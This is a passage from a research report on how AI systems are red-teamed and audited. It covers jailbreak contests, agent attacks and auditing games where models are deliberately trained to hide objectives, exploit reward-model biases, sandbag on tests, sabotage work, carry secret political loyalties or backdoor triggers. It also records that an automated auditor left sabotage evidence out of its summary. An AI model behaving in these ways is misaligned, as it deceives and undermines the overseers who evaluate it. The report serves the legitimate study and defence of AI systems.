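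The 100% success rate is for the participants collectively, which makes it much easier to reach. Suppose that each of 500 people has a 1% chance of breaking a defence. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. A crowd can therefore break every defence even if almost everyone in it fails against each one. A fairer comparison would run the automated search repeatedly, from different starting points, until it had cost as much as the contest.

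The human attackers also had some disadvantages. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Against some filters, the automated search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Such information can raise the success rate considerably. Against one defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with them.

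The gap between 69% and 100% may have narrowed, because the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks and much more capable models have appeared since October 2025. Nasr and colleagues claimed only that people remained a valuable complement to automated testing for the time being.

### People who write scripts

A larger study reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts made by 1,674 people between February 2024 and March 2025 on Crucible, a free website with 30 challenges based on language models. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs Crucible.

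Anyone could use the site, and people chose whether to write a script. Those who could write one probably knew more about security and cared more about winning, so they might have beaten the others by hand as well. Only about 5% of people's efforts on a challenge involved automation.

The researchers also had to guess who was using a script. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a statistical model and language models to classify the less obvious cases. Under these rules, a visitor who gives up after six prompts counts as a failed manual effort. If such visitors accounted for a quarter of the manual efforts, and all of them failed, the success rate among the rest would be about 63% (47.6% divided by 0.75), which would remove most of the gap.

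Other results suggest that the two approaches suit different problems. Automation did best on challenges that needed systematic search. People working by hand sometimes did better on tasks that needed an unusual idea, and when they could solve a task, they were often about five times as fast. Efforts that mixed manual work with scripts succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for scripts alone. People may turn to scripts after failing by hand on a hard problem, so the lower rate does not mean that manual work gets in the way.

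In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues compared a crowd of human contestants with a program that wrote its own attacks. Mulla and colleagues used records from Crucible to compare people who wrote scripts with people who did not, and in both groups a person decided what to try. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage filter outside its bounty also combined their own skill with automated tools. Neither comparison included a group of invited experts, so neither can show how such a group would compare with a crowd or a program. Finding out would require giving all three the same target, information and budget.

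### How much came from a few participants

In Gray Swan's contest of late 2025, the top 50 entrants, about 11% of the total, accounted for some 88% of the successful attacks. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, compared with two or three for the other 414. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

The top 50 participants may have been mainly the most persistent, since the top 50 also accounted for about 88% of all attempts. If the top 50 by successes and the top 50 by attempts were largely the same people, their attempts were no more likely to succeed than anyone else's, although they may have chosen harder targets. On Crucible, one user made 37,698 attempts, or 18% of the total.

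The attacks that worked in many scenarios are better evidence of individual skill. Dziemian and colleagues searched for groups of almost identical attacks that had succeeded in at least three scenarios, and found five. One person wrote every attack in the broadest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other groups also had a single author each, while nine people contributed to the fifth. Attacks with nearly the same wording naturally tend to have the same author, so the evidence of skill is how widely the first group worked rather than its single authorship.

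These templates also help explain why attacks kept succeeding throughout the contest. In ordinary software bounties, reports become rarer as a programme ages, but in this contest the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end. People could reuse an attack that worked, so they were not necessarily finding new weaknesses at that rate. For two of the models, successes rose sharply at about the time someone discovered a widely applicable template.

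If Gray Swan had instead invited 50 of the 464 entrants at random, the author of the broadest template would have had an 11% chance of being invited, and the chance of including at least one of the four single authors would have been about 37%. A small group is likely to miss the best attacks unless the organiser can tell who will find them, which isn't necessary with open entry. In Anthropic's open week, for example, the only clear universal jailbreak came from a team of two.

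Results on earlier tasks, like those in the 504-registrant contest, may be a better guide to whom to invite than a person's profession. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on Gray Swan's original Arena, which opened in September 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. An organiser who recruited only from computer security or biology would have missed the lawyer.

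### Gray Swan's contest of October 2026

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest on planted text. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the contest as a three-week public bounty on production agent harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools in a finished product. The contest follows at least six smaller rounds since late 2025. Because participants attack the software as well as the model, the results should be more relevant to real products than those of the first round, in which developers had switched off their filters.

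The rules require a human participant to drive each AI agent under test. If a participant ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't, Gray Swan bars them from this contest and later ones. It runs the attacks in simulated environments, monitors the agents, and has its own staff and outside testers check whether an agent could escape.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the number of people able and willing to attack the leading models had fallen. In 2024, people could usually jailbreak even the better-protected chatbots within about a day. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes much more technical knowledge. About 15,000 people still belong to the Arena's online community, but he said that number would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep members interested. Gray Swan profits from a large supply of testers, so it has little reason to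 exaggerate the shortage to its customers.

Gray Swan has added easier challenges and training certificates for beginners, and Fredrikson thought that an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. Kahn reports that top performers can be invited to test real systems with the company. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted people sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

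## Tests in which the flaw was planted beforehand

Gray Swan's contests, like the bounties run by Anthropic and OpenAI, record only the flaws that testers find. If testers report twelve, the system may have had twelve or two hundred. When testers find nothing, the hours they spent can be used to estimate how easily, at most, similar people could find a flaw, but not how many flaws exist. Comparing two groups' findings helps only partly, because both groups may have missed the same flaws.

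An organiser can get round this by planting a flaw and giving the system to people who don't know what it is. An editor could test a proofreader the same way by adding ten spelling mistakes to a manuscript. If the proofreader catches seven of them, the detection rate is 70%. In the AI version, called an auditing game, researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way, usually train it to hide this as well, and ask auditors to work out what is wrong. Auditors look for a hidden tendency in the model, whereas most of the invited testers described so far looked for a way past its safeguards, so the two tasks need somewhat different skills.

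### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They used a weakness in how developers train chatbots. During training, a second model, called a reward model, scores the chatbot's answers in place of human judges. If the reward model has an odd bias, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, the chatbot may learn to produce such answers.

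Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek out and exploit biases in reward models, and to conceal that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method. The model was first trained on invented documents about 52 of these biases, then rewarded for exploiting most of them and for hiding its objective. An auditor who noticed stray film recommendations had therefore found only a symptom, and still had to identify the objective behind it to win.

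According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams of human researchers that investigated the model found the objective. The team that failed had less access to the model than the others. This is only weak evidence that access made the difference, because if access were irrelevant and one team failed by chance, it would be this team one time in four. Four teams are also too few to give a useful detection rate, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

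Some evidence of the planted flaw was rare. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of samples revealed information about the reward-model biases when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, compared with 11.4% when it described the assistant from outside. To have a 95% chance of seeing a revealing sample, an auditor would need about 250 samples of the first kind but only 25 of the second. An auditor who stopped after thirty samples of the first kind would most likely have seen nothing revealing and concluded that the method didn't work.

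The replication used a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and somewhat different training. Both methods almost never worked on the replicated model. A detection rate therefore applies only to the model tested and the way the flaw was planted, even if a flaw in another model has the same description.

### Replacing the human teams with AI agents

Human auditors can't repeat a test once they know what the planted flaw is, and there aren't enough expert auditors to run it dozens of times with new people. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an attempt to solve both problems with AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

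A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If the runs were independent, four would have a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴). Pooling many agents did no better than that, perhaps because agents tended to fixate on early ideas, or because the pooling step did not always identify the right answer. Anthropic used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

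The agents' results give better evidence about how access matters than the human game does, because Anthropic could repeat the test with different tools. It found that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a search of the model's training data were key to winning. A developer can give invited testers both, but members of the public attacking a finished product normally have neither.

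Anthropic built another agent to hold hundreds of conversations with a model and look for anything worrying. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many transcripts that might be worrying, and a person had to read them.

### Fifty-six models with known flaws

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on documents that described it, and in others by training on conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

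An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the planted flaw, and it succeeded if any was right. This scoring is generous, since an auditor might reasonably list flattery or political bias for almost any chatbot.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
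| A copy of the model adjusted to be more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that starts many of the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| A helper that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

More information sometimes made the agent perform worse. After reading Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own and often pursued ideas from the summaries. The adjusted copies reported faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads. Without the helper, the techniques in the last three rows were of little use, and success stayed at around 35%. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. Organisers of human challenges may face a similar problem if they give testers a powerful tool without showing them how to use it.

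How the flaw was planted mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that a newer tool, which trains a model to report what it has learned, reached 59% on the 56 models, six percentage points above the next-best method in the same comparison.

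### False alarms

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted flaw, so it can't be used to test whether an auditor would wrongly suspect a healthy model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, included harmless models too. One team trained two models to sandbag, or hide an ability during a test, by doing badly on certain tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The team also prepared three harmless models, two of which had distracting habits such as switching languages halfway through an answer.

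A second team, of three or four people, had to identify which models were sandbagging. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal activity. They then had 80 more hours when they could also train the models, to see whether a correct example would bring out a hidden ability. The table gives the team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours, with training |
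|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes, on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first stage and two in the second. Their detection rate was 50% in both stages because they caught one of the two flawed models each time, first Oak and then Cedar. Accusing every model would have given them a detection rate of 100% and two correct answers out of five, as many as in their better stage. A detection rate therefore means little unless the organiser also counts false alarms. The same applies to ordinary challenges, where staff have to investigate every report.

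The extra access did help with Cedar. A single correct example raised its scores sharply, which revealed the hidden ability. The auditors ran out of time before trying this on Yew, or on the one test where Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors would probably have got both right if they had tried it, though that is easier to see once the answers are known.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result from a game at Anthropic. The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. One researcher, working with an automated auditor, classified all five correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

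Those saboteurs made little effort to hide, however. Some deleted files or discussed their plans in reasoning that the auditor could read. The automated auditor's overall report and scores still pointed to only one of them. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but left these out when it summarised some 2,100 transcripts. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. The human therefore added to the automated testing by judging the evidence rather than by inventing attacks.

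### When auditors know what to look for

Organisers also have to decide how much to tell the auditors. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, varied how much the auditors were told. They trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. They then tested the models with fixed sets of questions and with an automated auditor.

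The fixed questions never exposed the loyalty when the auditor assumed only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, or when the auditor knew the circumstances that triggered it. When the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, the best method worked in five of thirty attempts (17%), but most methods still worked rarely or never.

Lamerton and Roger also gave the automated auditor both facts and let it examine ordinary models that had no planted loyalty. The smallest of these produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, compared with 40% for the version trained to be loyal. Someone who tested only the trained version would have counted its loyal-looking answers as detections. The low rates in this study suggest that a general instruction to look for anything suspicious can fail where a specific one has some chance of working. They don't show what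 an invited group would achieve, because none of the auditors was a human expert adapting to the model's replies.

### An open contest with planted triggers

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street opened a contest that anyone could enter. It had trained hidden behaviours into three very large models, and entrants had to find the inputs that triggered those behaviours. The organisers supplied a smaller model for practice. Entrants could download the main models in full and inspect their internal activity, as a participant explains in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*.

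About 15 people solved the practice model. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another participant's account, reports that three people found the complete trigger and behaviour for one of the three main models, and that nobody fully identified the other two. The crowd's detection rate was therefore one in three, despite far better access than most bounties give.

An ordinary contest would probably have reported three winners and one broken model, and readers would have had no reason to suspect two more flaws remained. But the result isn't evidence in favour of invited experts either, because Jane Street did not give the same models to a selected group.

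### Estimating what nobody found

Most challenges have no planted flaws, but an organiser can still estimate how many flaws remain if two separate groups test the same system. Biologists count the fish in a lake in much the same way. They catch some, tag them and let them go, then make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in software.

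In a hypothetical case, invited experts find 20 flaws in a chatbot, and an open group working separately finds 35. Ten flaws are on both lists, so together the groups have found 45 different flaws. The open group found half of the experts' 20. If its 35 are also half of all the flaws, the chatbot has 70.

This simple estimate tends to run high when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use Chapman's version:

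N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each group found and m is the number that both found. In the example, that gives

N = (21 × 36) / 11 − 1 ≈ 68,

so the two groups missed about 23 flaws. The margin of error is wide. The usual formula gives a 95% range of roughly 45 to 90 flaws in all, so the groups may have missed almost nothing or as many flaws as they found.

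The estimate depends on four assumptions: the set of flaws stays the same throughout, the groups work independently, every flaw is equally easy to find, and the organiser can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. Invitation-only challenges for AI systems probably violate all four to some degree.

Shared techniques make the estimate too low. If both groups have read the same posts about jailbreaking, they will find many of the same flaws, and the large overlap will suggest that few remain. The estimate will be too high if the groups have different specialities. If the experts are biologists and the open group mostly tests for stolen data, the lists will hardly overlap even if each group has found nearly everything in its own field.

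Unequal difficulty among flaws can be a worse problem. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy and 80 are hard, and each group has an 80% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding any hard one. Each group will find about 20 flaws, with 13 in common. Chapman's formula then gives a total of about 31, which implies that the groups missed about four flaws, when they actually missed 73. A flaw that neither group could have found doesn't affect the overlap. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) warns that a related estimate also errs on the low side and covers only what the same search might still find.

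Matching reports is especially hard for jailbreaks because a developer often can't tell whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. If a stricter reviewer accepted seven matches instead of ten in the first example, the estimated total would rise from 68 to about 94.

The organiser also needs to record which flaws each group found alone and which both groups found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the same records for two factory inspectors. If a bounty pays only the first finder, the second has little reason to report the flaw, which makes the overlap look smaller and the estimate too high. To avoid this, the organiser could pay a small amount for duplicates, or keep the groups' reports separate and reward each group as though the other did not exist.

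Planted flaws can provide a check on the first example's estimate of 68 flaws. If the organiser had also planted ten flaws and the two groups had found six of them, the 45 natural flaws they found might also be 60% of all the natural flaws, which would put the total at 75. This is reasonably close to 68, but it assumes that the planted flaws were as hard to find as the natural ones.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

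Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually add them with a short burst of extra training on one subject, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite research showing that this leaves readable traces inside the model. A flaw that develops gradually over months of ordinary training may leave no such trace. Researchers also tend to plant behaviours that they can describe in a sentence, so that they can tell whether the auditors have found them.

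Other planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that hid its abilities by accident, or for reasons of its own, might reveal this in its written reasoning. The trainers also chose the tests and distracting habits to defeat the auditors. This reasonably represents what a malicious developer would do, but nobody is trying to hide a natural flaw.

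Some planted flaws barely show in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against the unmodified model, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be right. The 13 were smaller versions of the models behind AuditBench's main results, and those larger models had all shown their behaviours more strongly than their unmodified counterpart.

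A model may also have natural faults that its trainers never noticed, and an auditor who reports one gets no credit. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It makes auditors look less useful than they are, since a developer would want to hear about such a fault.

For a jailbreak challenge, a developer could plant a more realistic flaw by training a copy of its filter without any examples from, say, one branch of chemistry. Natural gaps in a filter probably arise in much the same way. After confirming that the gap exists, the developer could give the copy to an invited group and an open one for the same number of hours. None of these games has tested invited experts and an open crowd on the same planted flaw.

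## How scope, conduct rules and timing shape what is found

Red-team challenges differ in their rules as well as their testers, so when one group finds a flaw that another missed, the reason may be the rules more than the testers' skill. The table compares nine exercises.

| Exercise | Who was admitted | Target | What counted as success | Time and stage | Feedback | Payment | Secrecy | Published results |
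|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invited round, 2024 | 405 people, nearly all chosen from applicants | Prototype filters | One strategy that answered ten weapons questions in half detail | Two months, before release | Which answers passed, then one resubmission | Up to $15,000 per report, with partial awards | Sensitive details withheld | Hours, scores and grading method |
| Anthropic's public demo, 2025 | Anyone | Improved filters | Answers to eight chemical weapons questions | One week, before use in products | Almost immediate verdicts | $55,000 in all | Unclear | Participants, hours and winners |
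| Anthropic's standing programme, 2025–26 | Earlier participants and accepted applicants | Filters on released and forthcoming models | A universal jailbreak on weapons questions, later on biology only | Continuing, mostly after release | Staff replies, with practice questions in some rounds | Up to $35,000 | Agreement covers even repaired jailbreaks | Flaws and queries for four systems |
| OpenAI's biology bounties, 2025–26 | A vetted list and accepted applicants | Successive OpenAI products | One prompt that answered five or ten questions | Fixed rounds, then continuing, mostly after release | Not described | Up to $50,000 | Agreement covered all findings in the first three rounds | None |
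| NIST's online round, 2024 | Any adult in the United States | Three household applications | A breach of written limits | September and October, on test applications | Not described | No money | Plan to release anonymised conversations | Risk scores |
| CAMLIS, 2024 | Top scorers from NIST's round | Office products from four owners | Failures in six categories of risk | Two or three days, on production models | Not described | No money | Results withheld | Design only |
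| Singapore, 2024 | 54 people from nine countries | Four language models | An answer that an annotator accepted as biased | Half a day, on production models | Not described | Points for teams | Models under code names | Counts, rates and examples |
| Google's and Microsoft's live events, 2024–26 | Researchers with strong records | AI and cloud products | Mainly access to other people's data or permissions | Days to a month, after release | Engineers at the event | Per flaw, with bonuses at Microsoft | Microsoft allows publication after a fix | Mostly totals |
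| Gray Swan's agent contest, 2025 | Anyone | Agents run by 22 models | An agent broke a stated rule | Four weeks, before and after release | Verdicts and appeals | $171,800 in all | Model names hidden during the contest | Success rates by type of attack |

Any two of these exercises differ in more than one column, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of a single rule. The effects must be inferred from how each rule works and, for the wording of instructions, from one controlled experiment.

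### What a narrow target leaves out

A fixed list of questions makes results comparable. If two hundred people attack the same ten questions under the same grader, an attack that gets answers to six is more successful than one that gets answers to four. If testers choose their own targets, one may get a model to write an insult while another extracts a chemical procedure, and each counts as one success. A developer also needs a stable list to tell whether a new filter is better than the old one, so Anthropic made its systems harder to compare when it changed four questions between rounds.

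The drawback of a set scope is that nobody gets paid for looking outside it. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) give some idea of what companies leave out. They read the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Where policies addressed such flaws, they accepted reports of model theft 90% of the time and prompt injection 71%, but harmful output 45%, jailbreaks 27% and invented facts 17%.

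Piao and colleagues then compared these policies with a public database of 1,130 AI incidents. Companies and researchers concentrated on technical weaknesses, whereas most of the incidents involved unsafe content. The database depends on what journalists, users and researchers submit, so it probably contains more public embarrassments than unpublicised data thefts. Even so, a company that looked only at reports within its scope would have a poor idea of how its product was failing. Private programmes might fill some of the gap, but at ten of the companies only invited researchers could see what those programmes covered.

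An organiser can keep a fixed list for scoring and offer a smaller prize for anything serious outside it. Singapore's bonus for unusual examples worked a little like this, as did NIST's questionnaire, which asked about harm outside its scenarios. The extra reports take longer to judge because the organiser has no rubric for them.

### An experiment on the wording of instructions

Two organisers with the same target may describe the task differently. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and identified thirteen dimensions on which the instructions varied.

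Four of the thirteen factors concern the text: how specifically it names the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system they attack and how they access it, limits on their behaviour, their role, the method of evaluation, the format of reports, limits on time or queries, whether everyone works at the same time, and incentives. Human testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. NIST's and CAMLIS's participants were unpaid, while one group of professionals earned $2,000 each. Organisers often gave human testers a list of prohibited actions, but tended to instruct AI attackers to ignore legal and ethical limits.

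For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, all written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, AISI, Gray Swan and KAIST, a South Korean university. A language model rewrote each set nine times, once for each combination of three harms (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) and three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For bodily harm, the broad version targeted physical harm in general, the middle version targeted loss of life, and the most specific version targeted instructions for making a particular poison.

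The model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks from each set. An automated method then refined the attacks against each of five openly available models, producing 22,500 simulated attacks. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the responses from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812 for the analysis.

| Harm | Broad | Middling | Very specific |
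|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Across all three harms, very broad and very specific instructions both produced more successes than moderately specific ones. The rise from moderately to very specific instructions came entirely from attacks aimed at psychological harm. For physical harm and autonomy, success fell at each step towards a more specific target, by an amount that depended on the model. On GLM-5.2, which is heavily guarded, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for the two narrower versions. On the older of two small Mistral models, attacks aimed at autonomy succeeded 23.8% of the time with broad instructions and 9.7% with very specific ones.

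The experiment used only one subject for each harm at each level, so "very specific" meant just three requests: a passage from a copyrighted novel, a poison recipe and advice on self-harm. The models' safeguards against the self-harm request may simply have been weak, in which case the recovery has little to do with specificity. A broad instruction also lets the attacker pick easy requests, so its higher success rate does not necessarily mean that it exposes more serious flaws.

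The length of the instructions also mattered. Attacks from the shortest third succeeded 18.0% of the time, those from the middle third 14.9% and those from the longest third 19.2%. After the researchers adjusted for the other properties, attacks from the shortest third had the highest success rate.

Attacks succeeded more often under instructions with examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without) and less often under instructions that defined harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without). These two results are much weaker evidence, because the researchers compared five documents that already differed instead of adding or removing examples and definitions. Anthropic's and AISI's documents had examples, while Meta's and AISI's had definitions. AISI's rate cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. If each document supplied about as many usable attacks, the averages therefore imply that attacks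 succeeded about 13 percentage points more often under Anthropic's instructions than under Meta's (2 × 21.7 − 2 × 15.1). Meta's original asked testers to avoid openly offensive words and to keep each message to thirty words. Those limits could account for much of the difference if the rewritten versions kept them.

The choice of harm affected the success rate almost as much as the choice of target model. In the statistical analysis, a typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with an unnamed leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

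All the attackers were models, so the effect on invited people is untested, and there is good reason to expect it to differ. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off the attacking model's reasoning because it otherwise refused the task, and a definition of harm might make such a model even more cautious. A biologist who has signed up to attack a filter won't refuse, and may use the definition to work out which findings are worth reporting. Examples could help newcomers but lead experts to imitate them. An organiser with a hundred invited testers could measure the effect of examples by giving them to a random half.

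Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers publish their instructions with their results or, if the instructions are sensitive, describe them on the thirteen dimensions. OpenAI could describe the instructions for its biology bounties this way without revealing any of the questions.

### What testers may do

Rules about tools depend on where the test takes place. Microsoft has good reason to ban heavy automated traffic on a live service, because a script that sends thousands of requests can slow the product for customers. That reason doesn't apply to a separate copy of the system, where a ban would rule out the methods of the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage filter with automated tools.

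Some organisers let testers show that an attack is possible without carrying it out. Feffer and colleagues reprint the instructions from a Gray Swan study in which security professionals attacked a computer network. The professionals could do almost anything except destructive actions such as deleting data, and for those they documented how the attack would work. If an action seemed likely to cause more harm than it was worth, they had to stop and ask. These rules kept the network running, but a documented attack is weaker evidence than a completed one, since it might have failed at the last step.

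Exempting invited testers from account bans lets them repeat an unreliable attack, but it also removes one of the product's defences from the test. The developer could have a tester search for attacks from an exempt account and then repeat her best one from an ordinary account. The first stage would test the filter, and the second would show whether monitoring detected her and, if so, how much she had obtained by then.

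As few people as possible should handle dangerous output. In its 2024 round, Anthropic used message numbers to retrieve the original exchanges, which can spare testers from keeping their own copies. Feffer and colleagues end their published examples before the operative details, and offer the full records only to researchers and developers' safety teams on request. They also warn that people still have to read the results of automated testing, and they had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm themselves.

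Restricting access to the output also prevents outsiders from checking how harmful it was. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, propose a solution in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They want developers to publish their standards for what counts as a serious jailbreak and let an independent specialist hear appeals. The specialist could see the output in confidence, and the public would learn how often the developer overruled the specialist.

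Once a tester has a finding, the disclosure rules determine who else can act on it. Anthropic's biology programme restricts what participants may say even after a repair, though the case for restricting totals is weaker than the case for restricting prompts. By contrast, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 to Anthropic without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once Anthropic has agreed the timing. This channel pays nothing, so it is better suited to people who have already found a jailbreak than to people deciding whether to look for one.

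Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent body to receive reports, warn every affected developer at once and allow publication after a limited delay. Software has had such an arrangement since 1988, when the CERT/CC coordination centre began taking reports. Whether it would work for jailbreaks depends partly on whether developers can fix them within a few months. Google says that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Anthropic's experiment in training a filter on variations of earlier attacks supports their view, although it also led to more refusals of harmless biology questions. A new class of attack might still take much longer to fix.

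### Safe harbour for people without an invitation

Invited testers have permission that most outsiders lack. Many developers' terms of service prohibit the behaviour that a safety test requires, and a developer can close the account of a tester who breaks them, or sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that such terms discourage honest research, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

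Several of the same researchers turned the argument into a proposal for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). They had examined seven large developers and found that none fully protected outside evaluators. Some developers paid people who reported security flaws, but few offered anything comparable for safety research. The brief recommends that developers adopt safe harbours for good-faith testing and that policymakers make this a priority. Under the proposal, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains, companies would protect research even when it exposed them to criticism, and researchers would respect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

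American law partly protects researchers. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking statute, CyberScoop reports. Companies can still sue. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, copyright law probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that has a purpose other than security. Someone studying bias could therefore face more legal risk than someone looking for a data leak.

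In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise for companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that protection should cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, and that researchers should have to show they met the conditions. Developers could promise this protection by contract without waiting for legislation.

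Written protection is still uncommon. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. More than a third of the 264 companies had no reporting channel at all, so about 54 companies, or one in five, had a clause. A clause may cover only flaws within the published scope, which often excludes jailbreaks.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Requiring testers to report flaws promptly and hand over the evidence helps, because a criminal is unlikely to do so. But if the developer checks these conditions only afterwards, its automatic systems may suspend an honest researcher in the meantime, and a dishonest one may already have the harmful output they wanted. Registering testers beforehand avoids both problems, but it means that testers are again selected. That drawback seems acceptable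 for tests involving biological weapons. A broad safe harbour carries much less risk for tests of bias or invented facts, where an answer gives an attacker little.

Safe harbour also affects any comparison between invited experts and everyone else. If only invited testers can make hundreds of attempts without losing their accounts, some of their extra findings come from being allowed to keep trying rather than from greater ability.

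### Testing before release and watching afterwards

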